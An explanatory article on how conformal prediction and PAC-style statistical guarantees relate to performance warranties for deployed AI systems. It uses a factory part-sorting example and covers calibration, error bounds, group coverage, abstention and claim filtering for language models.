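# Can distribution-free statistical guarantees support warranties on deployed AI systems?

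## What do a performance warranty and a statistical guarantee each promise?

A performance warranty is a contract term under which a seller owes the customer a remedy, usually money, if a product misses a stated level of performance. Some sellers of artificial intelligence (AI) now offer such warranties because even the best-engineered systems make errors. According to the product page for *aiSure*, an insurance line for AI errors from the German reinsurer Munich Re, a warranty on accuracy makes the purchase less risky for the customer but puts a liability on the seller's balance sheet.

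A statistical guarantee is a mathematical result about how often a system errs, given some assumptions about the data. One large family of these results is conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), interest among statisticians and machine-learning researchers has grown rapidly in the last ten years or so. A related family is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Both yield statements of the form "at most 5% errors". A warranty can have the same form, but its 5% refers to something different, so the theorem alone is not enough to support the warranty.

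### A factory that sorts parts

Suppose a factory buys a system that photographs each part coming off the line and sorts it into one of several classes: sound, scratched, cracked or wrong size. The model is the trained program that takes a photograph and gives each class a score. The label is the correct class, as a competent inspector would determine it. Before the system goes live, the seller sets aside 1,000 labelled parts that were not used in training, called the calibration set. (In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) consider about 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes.) The seller uses the model's scores on those parts to compute a cut-off, and in operation the system returns every class whose score meets the cut-off. A part with only one returned class goes straight to the bin for that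 class, while a part with several goes to a human.

An error is a set that lacks the correct class. If a part is cracked, "sound" is an error, but "scratched or cracked" is not, even though it leaves the decision open. The loss is a number assigned to each outcome, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A different contract might use the cost of each mistake in euros, since shipping a cracked part is worse than scrapping a good one. The risk is the expected value of the loss. With a loss of 1 or 0, the risk is the error rate, which the seller warrants will not exceed 5%.

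Under this definition, a system that returned all four classes for every part would never err, but it would also sort nothing. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) mentions this trivial way of meeting the target. A bad model moves some way towards it, because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out, the sets grow when the model fits the data poorly. So a 5% warranty protects the factory against wrong answers but does not guarantee how much inspection work the system saves. A cap on the share of parts that go to a human would have to be a separate term, and the theorem about errors does not supply one.

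### Three statements about the same 5%

Now take three things that somebody might write about this factory:

- If the calibration parts and the next part are exchangeable, the chance that the next set lacks the correct class is at most 5%.
- In March, 61 of the 1,000 sets returned at this factory lacked the correct class.
- For every month in which the error rate exceeds 5%, the seller will pay the factory €10,000.

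The statement about the next part is a probability statement that assumes exchangeability. Informally, this means that the 1,000 calibration parts and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, so each of the 1,001 was equally likely to come last. The assumption holds for independent draws from one unchanging source and for random sampling without replacement from a fixed stock. It fails if the new part comes from a worn mould that was fresh during calibration.

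Given exchangeability, the result is distribution-free. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the term for results that need no assumption about the shape of the data, such as a bell curve or a smooth relation between photograph and class. Conformal prediction also places no condition on the quality of the model, and it works with small samples as well as large ones. However, it still depends entirely on the parts in the calibration set being exchangeable with the parts that come later.

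The 5% in this statement is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new calibration set and a new part. The factory calibrates only once, so its own rate may be higher or lower than 5%.

The figure for March is a factual claim. It contains no probability at all: somebody counted, and the count is right or wrong. How far can it stray from 5% when every assumption holds? Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, worked out the exact answer for a finite batch of future cases, and it depends only on the target rate, the size of the calibration set and the size of the batch. For a 5% target, 1,000 calibration parts and a month of 1,000 parts, his formula gives these chances:

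| Measured error rate in the month | Chance, with every assumption satisfied |
|---|---|
| above 5% | about 46% |
| above 6% | about 14% |
| above 7% | about 2% |

Even when the system works exactly as the theory describes, a month has a nearly even chance of exceeding the warranted 5% error rate, because the method aims at 5% with hardly any safety margin. Angelopoulos and Bates also give a lower limit on the chance of an error, which puts it between 4.9% and 5% with 1,000 calibration parts and no tied scores. Months over 5% tend to cluster because, as Marques notes, all the future sets depend on the same calibration set. An unlucky calibration set can give one factory a long run of such months while its neighbour has almost none.

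PAC-style guarantees close part of this gap. Under these guarantees, the risk of the resulting system is at most a chosen level, with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. This bound applies to the one system the factory has, which is much closer to what a customer wants to know, but it still concerns the long-run rate and not the count for March.

The sentence about €10,000 is a promise that the seller can keep or break, not a claim that can be true or false. The promise depends on a trigger, the measured event that requires the seller to pay. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, gave a similar example, a promise that a quality-control system will detect 95% of defects, with the threshold written into the policy. In our factory, the trigger is more than 50 errors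 in a month of 1,000 parts. March's count was above 50, so the seller owes the money whether the model has got worse or the month was unlucky.

A contract could instead require the seller to pay only when there is good evidence that the underlying rate has risen above 5%. The factory, rather than the seller, would then bear the cost of months when the measured rate exceeds 5% by chance. Either version is legitimate, but if the contract doesn't specify whether it means the measured rate or the underlying one, the parties are likely to disagree the first time the count reaches 51.

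### What statistics could do for the seller

A seller can offer a performance warranty without proving anything about how often the product will fail. It can expect to break the promise regularly and recover the cost through the price, as ordinary manufacturers do. The international accounting standard IAS 37, published by the IFRS Foundation, gives the example of a company that sells goods with a six-month warranty. From past experience, the company expects 75% of the goods to have no defects, 20% to have minor defects and 5% to have major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one, so the company sets aside 20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million, or 400,000. This is an estimate based on management's judgement and experience of similar transactions, and it only has to be good enough on average across many sales.

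A warranty is worth something to the factory if the seller reliably pays claims, even if the seller understands nothing about the model's errors. The seller may simply have charged enough to cover those claims, so the existence of a warranty isn't evidence that anyone has bounded the error rate. Statistical methods are useful here only if they do some job better than experience and a margin in the price would. The three candidates are setting the threshold, pricing the warranty, and detecting a breach.

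A bound is most obviously useful for setting the threshold. A seller who calibrates for 5% and also warrants 5% should expect to pay €10,000 in 46% of months, or €4,600 a month on average. Warranting 7% instead would reduce the expected payment to about €240 a month. Alternatively, the seller could keep the warranty at 5% and calibrate the system for 3%, which by Marques's formula makes the chance of a breach in any month less than 1%. The system would then produce larger sets, so the human inspector would have to check more parts. The seller can choose the calibrated and warranted rates separately and use the theory to decide how far apart to set them. Insurers seem to reason similarly. In Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications with Munich Re's Michael Berger*, the guaranteed threshold depends on a good representation of the probability distribution of the performance metric.

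A premium should reflect the expected payout, so pricing requires a good estimate of how often the model is wrong. A cautious upper bound on the error rate would overstate the payout. The same principle applies to reserves under IAS 37, where uncertainty "does not justify the creation of excessive provisions". In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Munich Re staff, propose a way to estimate the error rate from held-out labelled data. They note that a classifier's own probabilities are a poor guide because they are often over-confident for the top classes. Conformal prediction usually fixes the probability of containing the correct class and then finds a set of classes to match. They instead take the model's answer as the set and estimate the probability that it contains the correct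 class. They acknowledge that it remains unclear whether theory can guarantee that the estimate errs on the cautious side. A price can include a loading for that error, but the estimate would not be an adequate basis for telling a customer that the error rate cannot exceed 5%.

If the trigger is a simple count, anyone with the labels can detect a breach by counting errors. Working out why it happened is harder. The 61 errors in March are over the limit, but a healthy system would produce more than 60 in about one month in seven, so March alone is weak evidence that anything has changed. The seller needs to know whether to repair the model, and any insurer needs to know whether it is still covering the system it priced. The customer has reason to ask whether the provider has switched models. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) argue in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that a provider can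 silently send requests to a cheaper and weaker model, and that the randomness of the outputs makes the switch hard to spot.

### Four conditions

The calculation of the threshold, and of any price based on calibration data, is only as reliable as its assumptions. The table above took all of these assumptions to hold, but four of them can fail in a working factory.

The guarantee holds only if the deployment data are like the calibration data. If the factory changes its steel supplier and the new parts are shinier, the photographs will differ from the ones used for calibration, even though a crack is still a crack. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the factory's customer tightens its tolerances, a mark that used to count as sound now counts as a scratch. The photographs are the same but some of the correct answers have changed, which is called concept shift. *Insuring AI*, Prosiegel's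 talk for actuaries on Munich Re's business, lists these two changes as the performance risks of an AI model. In practice, an insurer needs to know how much a shift of a given size weakens the guarantee.

The statistical guarantee also assumes that nobody has manipulated the inputs. A subcontractor whose pay depends on the share of parts judged sound has a motive to find a coating or lighting angle that hides cracks in the photograph. Such manipulation also makes deployment data differ from calibration data, but it needs separate treatment because a person looking for the model's weak spots will keep going until errors appear, while a change of steel supplier shifts the error rate by accident and perhaps only a little.

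The model must stay the same, because the cut-off was calculated from its scores and a retrained model gives different ones. Sellers update their systems for good reasons, often without the customer seeing. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes updates to the large general-purpose models behind many products as obscure to the people who use those products. A seller may also change models to save money. In an example that Velasevic and colleagues take from a public leaderboard of AI agents, the better of two models succeeds 1.22 times as often as the weaker one and costs about 3.4 times as much to run. A provider who can substitute the weaker model unseen has a strong incentive to do so.

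Finally, the labels must be trustworthy, both when the seller computes the cut-off and when somebody counts the errors in March. In our factory, a human inspects only the parts for which the system returned several classes. When the system returns "sound" for a cracked part, the part goes into the bin for sound parts and no inspector sees it, so the most damaging errors never get a label in the normal course of work. To measure the warranted rate, someone has to pull parts from the bins at random and inspect them. Whether the factory or the seller employs that person, the employer has a financial interest in the count, because enough errors would require the seller to pay the factory €10,000.

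## How are conformal and PAC-style guarantees computed?

Suppose for now that all four conditions hold in the factory and the seller needs a cut-off. The seller can compute one from the same 1,000 labelled parts by several methods, and their guarantees differ in ways that matter for a warranty.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction, splits the labelled data into one portion for training and another for calibration. It needs a conformal score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case. For classifiers, Angelopoulos and Bates use 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. If the model gives "cracked" a probability of 0.9, the conformal score of "cracked" is 0.1.

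The seller then takes three steps, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the target error rate:

1. Compute the conformal score of the correct class for each calibration part.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off. (The brackets mean "round up".)
3. For each new part, compute the score of every class and return all the classes that score no higher than the cut-off.

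With 1,000 parts and a 5% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so the cut-off is the 951st smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the system returns every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If a new photograph gets 0.62 for "sound", 0.30 for "scratched", 0.06 for "cracked" and 0.02 for "wrong size", the system returns "sound or scratched" and the part goes to a human.

The proof uses only ranks. The returned set contains the correct class exactly when that class's score is no higher than the cut-off, which is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 calibration scores. Suppose the new part's score is ranked with those 1,000 from smallest to largest, with no ties. If the parts are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 1,001st. The set contains the correct class if the new score ranks anywhere from 1st to 951st, which has a probability of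 951/1,001, or 95.005%.

This is also why the formula uses n + 1. Taking the 950th of 1,000 scores would give coverage of 950/1,001, or 94.9%, just short of the 95% target. Ties can raise coverage but never push it below the target.

The argument works even for a useless model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of classes, just large enough to reach the target. The choice of score also affects which cases have more errors. Sets built from the simple score above tend to cover hard groups of cases too little and easy ones too much, so they describe an alternative score that adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one.

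The same procedure can be described as a test of each candidate answer. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the conformal p-value of a case as the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as large as its own, with a random rule for ties. The set contains the answers whose p-value is above α. If "cracked" has a p-value of 0.03 for some photograph, only 3% of the parts fit their class as badly or worse, so the system leaves "cracked" out.

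### The luck of a single calibration

The 95.005% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new parts. Once the seller has fixed the cut-off, the system has one true coverage, which is the share of all future parts whose correct class scores at or below that cut-off. This coverage may differ from 95%.

To find out, replace each calibration score by its percentile among the scores of all future parts. If the parts are independent draws and there are no ties, these percentiles are 1,000 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true coverage is the 951st smallest of them. That quantity follows a known curve, the Beta(951, 50) distribution, with a mean of 95.005% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The general form, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk, is Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a 5% target it gives:

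| Calibration parts | Rank of the cut-off | Standard deviation of the true error rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 2.1 points | 44% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 0.7 points | 48% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st | 0.2 points | 49% | under 0.01% |

More data makes the true rate much less likely to miss the 5% target by a wide margin, but the chance that it exceeds the target rises slowly towards one half. This happens because the procedure is designed to hit the target, and more data brings the true rate closer to it.

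These probabilities are for the long-run rate. The probability that a month's count exceeds 6% was higher, at about 14%, because the count in a month of 1,000 parts also varies by chance, on top of the variation from calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the count in a finite batch as a binomial variable (like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses) whose underlying rate is drawn from the Beta curve.

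The problem is worst where labelled data are scarce. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues give the example of aircraft design, where engineers want the error of a stress prediction for each region of the aircraft but have only a few costly data points for some regions. They argue that the average guarantee loses much of its relevance there. They propose replacing it with a guarantee that bounds the coverage of one particular predictor and approaches the usual result as the amount of data grows.

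### Certifying the system actually in use

A PAC-style guarantee has the form

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here R is the true risk of the calibrated system, ε is the promised limit and δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky calibration set. R already averages over future cases, so the probability refers only to the calibration draw. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1940s in their work on "tolerance regions", which contain a given share of a population with a given confidence.

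If the system is already fixed, a count of errors is enough to get such a guarantee. Suppose the seller tests it on 1,000 fresh, independent parts. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing 38 errors or fewer would be 4.3%, and the chance of seeing 39 or fewer would be 6.0%. The seller can therefore certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence only if the test finds at most 38 errors. In general, the exact binomial bound is the highest error rate at which the chance of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least δ.

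Usually, though, the seller wants to choose the cut-off and certify it with the same data. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how. The seller computes an upper confidence bound on the risk for every possible cut-off. The seller then starts from the most cautious cut-off, which returns every class, and moves towards smaller sets for as long as the bound stays below ε.

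The seller can safely try many cut-offs, even though one of them could pass by luck, because larger sets never increase the loss. At the borderline cut-off, the true risk is exactly ε, and every cut-off with too high a risk gives smaller sets than this one. To reach any of those, the seller must first pass the borderline, which requires the confidence bound there to be below ε when the true risk is ε. By the definition of the bound, that happens with probability at most δ.

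In the factory, this procedure selects the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st, leaving 38 calibration parts above the cut-off. The chance that the long-run error rate exceeds 5% falls from 48% to about 4%. The chance of a month with more than 50 errors falls from 46% to about 10%, which reduces the expected payment from €4,600 a month to a little under €1,000. The procedure requires more human inspection, because the seller now has to aim for an average error rate of 3.9% to be confident that this particular system's long-run rate is at most 5%.

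The method also works when some errors count more than others. Bates and colleagues give the example of a brain scan, where leaving "stroke" out of the set might have a loss of 100 and leaving out "normal" a loss of 0.1. Only the formula for the confidence bound changes, but the choice of formula can matter a great deal. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed risk. With 1,000 parts and 95% confidence, this adds 3.9 percentage points, so the seller could certify an error rate of at most 5% only with 11 errors or fewer, compared with 38 under the exact binomial bound. Bates and colleagues recommend the binomial bound for 0-or-1 errors and, for other bounded losses, a more recent bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which gets tighter when the losses vary little.

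They also prove that if the loss has no upper limit, no useful bound of this kind exists without further assumptions. However many cases the seller has checked, they might not include a very rare one with an enormous loss. A seller who promises to pay for whatever damage a cracked part causes therefore cannot get a distribution-free bound on the expected cost. Capping the payment per part limits the loss, so the methods can be used again.

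### When larger sets do not always help

Some sensible warranties break the rule that more caution never increases the loss. Suppose the factory wants the system to be wrong on at most 5% of the parts that skip human review. The seller can set a threshold and let the system act alone only when the model's top probability exceeds it. Raising the threshold sends both wrong and right answers to human review, so the error rate among the remaining parts can rise or fall.

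*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds ε. The seller lists the settings in advance and uses the calibration data to compute a p-value for each one, which is an upper bound on the probability of observing a loss this low if the hypothesis were true. The seller keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for multiple tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting kept has a risk of at most ε. The seller can therefore use the same data to choose any of them, such as the one that sends the fewest parts to a human.

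The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 settings and 95% confidence overall, each setting has to pass at the 0.05% level. For an ordinary error rate over all 1,000 parts, a setting could then make at most 28 errors and still pass, down from 38. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the limit at 38, provided that the seller orders the settings without looking at the calibration data. The seller starts with the most promising setting, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure.

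Learn then Test can also handle several promises at once, such as an error limit and a cap on the share of parts sent to a human. The seller tests each setting against both limits and uses the larger of the two p-values. If no setting passes, this model and these data cannot support the two promises together, which is useful to know before signing.

### Bounding only the average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction in a different way, keeping the original average guarantee but allowing a wider choice of loss. For each setting, the method sums the calibration losses, adds the largest possible loss B for the unseen case, and divides by n + 1. It then chooses the least cautious setting for which the result is at most α. In the factory, (errors + 1)/1,001 must not exceed 5%, which allows 49 errors and gives the 951st score again, because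 split conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

The proof extends the argument from ranks. A seller who already knew the loss of the new case could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases was at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The real seller assumes the worst about the new case and so chooses a setting at least as cautious. If more caution never increases the loss, the real seller's expected loss is also at most α.

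An experiment in the same paper tested an average guarantee on a system that marks the pixels of growths called polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the system missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the mean loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the loss was above 10% in many of the splits.

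As with risk-controlling prediction sets, the proof fails when more caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed an example in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for such cases, but with tradeoffs.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case enters or leaves the data used to choose the setting. If the change is at most β, the seller can aim for α − β and still keep the average risk below α. He tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a classifier that could decline to answer and a target of 90% accuracy on the answers it gave. With 1,000 calibration images, the estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without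 the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its results varied more. The weak point for a warranty is that he estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and this estimate has not yet been proved reliable.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid the estimate by giving an explicit correction for a finite list of m settings. The correction grows with √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration cases, and they prove that no correction for this selection rule can grow more slowly in general. With 100 settings and 1,000 calibration cases, it is 5.6 percentage points, more than the factory's whole 5% target. It falls to 1.8 points with 10,000 cases and 0.56 with 100,000.

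They also ran an object-detection test with a target risk of 33%, using 2,500 calibration images and 800 test images in each of 3,000 random splits. The uncorrected method exceeded the target in about 48% of the splits, compared with about 1% for the corrected method. The uncorrected method's mean risk was close to 33%, so it roughly met a guarantee on average risk, which allows individual calibrations to exceed the target about half the time.

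### Which guarantee suits a warranty?

The average form suits a contract under which the seller pays in proportion to the number of errors. If the seller owes €20 for every wrong part and the factory sorts 1,000 parts a month, a 5% average guarantee limits the expected bill to €1,000 a month. A seller with many factories, each calibrated separately, can expect good and bad calibration draws to roughly cancel out.

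But our factory's contract pays €10,000 whenever the count passes 50, and the seller has calibrated only once. The expected bill therefore depends on this particular system's error rate, which has a 48% chance of being above the warranted level under the average form. The PAC form is the right one for a warranty based on a single calibration, because the average form averages over other calibration sets that the customer will never see.

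A PAC-style guarantee always leaves some probability δ that the true error rate is above the limit. A seller who calibrates separately for 200 factories at 95% confidence should be prepared for as many as ten of them to have a true error rate above the limit, and the calibration data will not show which ones. If the seller instead calibrates once and ships the same system to 200 identical factories, either all the warranties are soundly based or none are. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes the test only slightly stricter, reducing the allowance in the factory example from 38 errors to 34.

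Neither form accounts for later changes in the data. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test as static methods, in which the user computes the thresholds once and deploys them indefinitely.

### The cost of small error rates

A 5% error rate is modest. For a system that approves payments or checks brake parts, a customer might want 0.1%, or one in a million. The best possible evidence is a test with no errors at all. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of n independent cases without an error would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the seller needs this to be no more than δ. Solving for n gives the number of labelled cases:

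| Error rate to certify | Cases at 95% confidence, no errors | Cases at 99% confidence, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, the required sample size n is roughly 3 divided by the error rate to be certified. A factory that sorts 1,000 parts a month would need three months to certify an error rate of 0.1% and 250 years to certify one in a million, and someone would have to inspect every part.

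These are also minimum figures, because they require a test with no errors. A single error raises the requirement for a 0.1% error rate from 2,995 cases to about 4,740. A system's true error rate also has to be far below the warranted rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the warranted level, would get through 2,995 cases without an error only 22% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, it would need a true rate of about 0.0017%, nearly one-sixtieth of the warranted rate.

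Based on simulations, Bates and colleagues offer a more encouraging rule of thumb of around 1,000 calibration cases for a 10% risk, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. These numbers are meant to keep the upper bound within about 10% of the true risk. That seems optimistic for simple error counts when the risk is low. With 10 errors in 10,000 cases, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the exact upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.17%.

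The bell-curve approximation is not a safe shortcut either. Bates and colleagues found that it often fails to give the stated confidence when the true risk is small and the sample is not large. If the sample contains no errors, the approximation puts the upper limit at exactly zero.

Settling for the average guarantee reduces the number of calibration cases needed by about two thirds, but the number is still large. When α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the conformal recipe calls for a rank higher than n, which no calibration score has, so the system has to return every class for every part. A one-in-a-million target therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the cut-off is the largest score in the set, and there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is higher than one in a million.

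## What does an average guarantee leave out for a single customer?

Even if all four conditions hold and the true error rate is exactly 5%, the errors may fall unevenly across the parts. For example, if 90% of the parts have an error rate of 3% and the other 10% have a rate of 23%, the overall rate is still 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

Suppose the seller has ten customers of equal size and computed one cut-off from a pool of all their parts. The difficult tenth of parts may all come from one factory, which casts its parts in a duller alloy. That factory gets about 230 wrong sets in a month of 1,000 parts, while each of the others gets about 30. If the contract counts errors at each factory separately, the seller owes that factory €10,000 practically every month, and the 5% guarantee gave the seller no reason to expect this. If the contract uses the average over all ten customers, the factory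 with 23% errors has no better claim than a factory with 3%.

Statisticians call the average guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the same guarantee for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

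Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of answer. If a factory buys a system to find cracked parts and 2% of its parts are cracked, a system that never returns "cracked" but is otherwise perfect would still comfortably meet the warranty, because its error rate is 2%.

### Why nobody can promise 95% for every part

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no distribution-free method can replace the average guarantee with a useful promise of 95% coverage for every photograph.

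To see why, suppose a photograph shows a part that looks sound, and two factories are identical except that, in the second, parts that look almost exactly like this one are cracked. If these lookalikes are rare enough, 1,000 calibration parts will almost certainly include none of them. The seller then sees the same data from both factories and has to treat the photograph the same way. Since the promise must hold in both factories, the system has to return "cracked" for this photograph about 95% of the time. The same argument works for the other classes and almost any other photograph.

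For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues state the result as intervals of infinite expected length. A seller can keep the promise by ignoring the input and returning, at random, every possible answer 95% of the time and no answer the rest of the time. The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as responses to a form with three tick-boxes, because the seller can collect many cases of each.

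Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee that covers every subgroup making up at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to aim for an overall error rate of α × δ. To keep the error rate within 5% in every possible tenth of the parts, the seller aims for 0.5% overall, so that even if all the errors fell in one tenth, its error rate would be 5%. In our factory, this leaves four calibration parts above the cut-off instead of 49. To protect a customer with 1% of the parts, the seller would have to aim for 0.05%, and with only 1,000 calibration parts the system would have to return every class. Barber and colleagues proved for numerical predictions that no method can protect all such subgroups and do essentially better than this.

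Protecting only groups of similar cases is easier, but it can still require too much data. Suppose a group consists of all parts whose photographs are within some distance of a given photograph. Another result in the same paper shows that 1,000 labelled cases are too few for a useful guarantee over all such groups when each input consists of 2,001 or more numbers. A greyscale photograph of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500.

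### Groups that the contract names

A guarantee becomes practical again if the parties list the groups in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, calibrates each group separately, so each group needs its own data. If the seller splits 1,000 calibration parts evenly among ten factories, each cut-off depends on only 100 parts, and the chance that a given factory's true error rate exceeds 6% rises from 8% to 28%. The seller can also set a separate cut-off for each class, which would address the missed cracks. But if 2% of the parts are cracked, the calibration set contains only about 20 cracked parts, and a 5% target needs at least 19.

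For a PAC-style guarantee that holds for all ten factories at once, the seller could test 1,000 parts from each, which means someone would have to inspect 10,000 parts. The Bonferroni correction would lower the maximum number of errors for each factory to pass from 38 to 32.

Groups often overlap, since a part can belong to a factory, a night shift and a type of casting. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, handle this by replacing the single cut-off with one that depends on the groups a part belongs to. They fit the adjustment for each group by quantile regression, a method for estimating a chosen percentile. They include the new part in the fit with the calibration parts, trying possible values for its unknown score, so the argument from exchangeability still holds.

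The resulting coverage is at least 1 − α in every listed group. If the scores have no ties, it exceeds that level by at most

k / ((n + 1) × p),

where k is the number of groups, n the number of calibration cases and p the group's share of all cases. With ten groups that each contain a tenth of the parts, 10,000 calibration parts keep the excess below about 1 percentage point. With 1,000 parts the limit is about 10 points, which is no limit at all for a 95% target, so the sets might be much larger than necessary. If the number of groups reaches n + 1, the method returns every possible answer.

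Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on predictions of violent crime rates in American communities, with 650 calibration cases and a 90% target. Ordinary split conformal prediction met the target on average but not when they weighted the results towards communities with particular racial make-ups. Their method met it under all the weightings they had specified. They could also estimate where coverage would fall short for groups without a full guarantee, such as older communities. A seller could give a customer this kind of estimate before they agree on a threshold.

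The method's guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, so one factory can get a bad cut-off from an unlucky calibration set. Someone also has to know which groups matter. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that the stronger guarantee tends to produce larger prediction sets. A customer should therefore ask for its own parts, and any product line it cares about, to be listed as separate groups.

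### Limits on how often the system may decline

The 5% guarantee covers the error rate across all parts, so the error rate among the parts that skip human review can be higher. Suppose a human reviews half the parts and all the errors are in the other half. A 5% error rate overall then means that the system gets 10% of that other half wrong. Statisticians call the error rate among the cases that the system handles alone, here 10%, the selective risk.

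A seller can lower the selective risk by making the system decline more cases. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured this trade-off on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. When the system answered 98.7% of the questions, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. A stricter confidence threshold cut the error rate to 9.4%, but the system then answered only 63.7% of the questions. It would have answered about half of the extra declined questions correctly.

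Some of this loss is unavoidable. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers every case and α the target error rate for the answers it gives. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that the system must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, even if every declined case would have been an error. For Ortiz's figures this minimum is about 16%, but the system declined 36%. The excess over this minimum depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so a seller with better scores can offer the same error rate with fewer referrals.

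A seller can also certify the separate cap on referrals that such a warranty needs. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, note that a certificate for the error rate alone can be "vacuously safe" if the system declines nearly everything. Their procedure certifies both limits together or issues no certificate. It needs more labelled data as the margin between the promise and the best the system can do gets smaller. In their simulations, halving that margin roughly quadrupled the data needed. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a similar joint guarantee that also covers the usefulness of the output, and lets the seller choose the thresholds from the data.

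### Removing claims from generated text

A language model's answer to an open question does not come from a short list of classes, so returning a set of possible answers is rarely practical. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed making a single answer less specific until it is safe. Their method has four steps:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and score each claim by how likely it is to be true. One of their scores counts how often the claim appears in five other answers to the same question.
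2. Label each claim as right or wrong.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every wrong claim.
4. Pick one of these thresholds by the rank rule of split conformal prediction, and delete every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

If a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th president, the filter should delete the birthplace and keep the presidency. On average, at least 1 − α of the filtered answers contain no wrong claim. In tests with GPT-4 and 50 prompts per dataset, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of biographies with no wrong claim from under a third to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims.

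In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they applied the original method to answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, it kept only 2% of the claims. A method that Cherian and colleagues published in 2024 kept 31%. Noh and Lee's group kept 50% with their own method, which combines scores from three language models and calibrates each group of questions separately. At an 80% target, the original method met the target on average but reached only 73% for the questions with the highest risk of false claims. Calibrating each group separately raised that figure to 80%.

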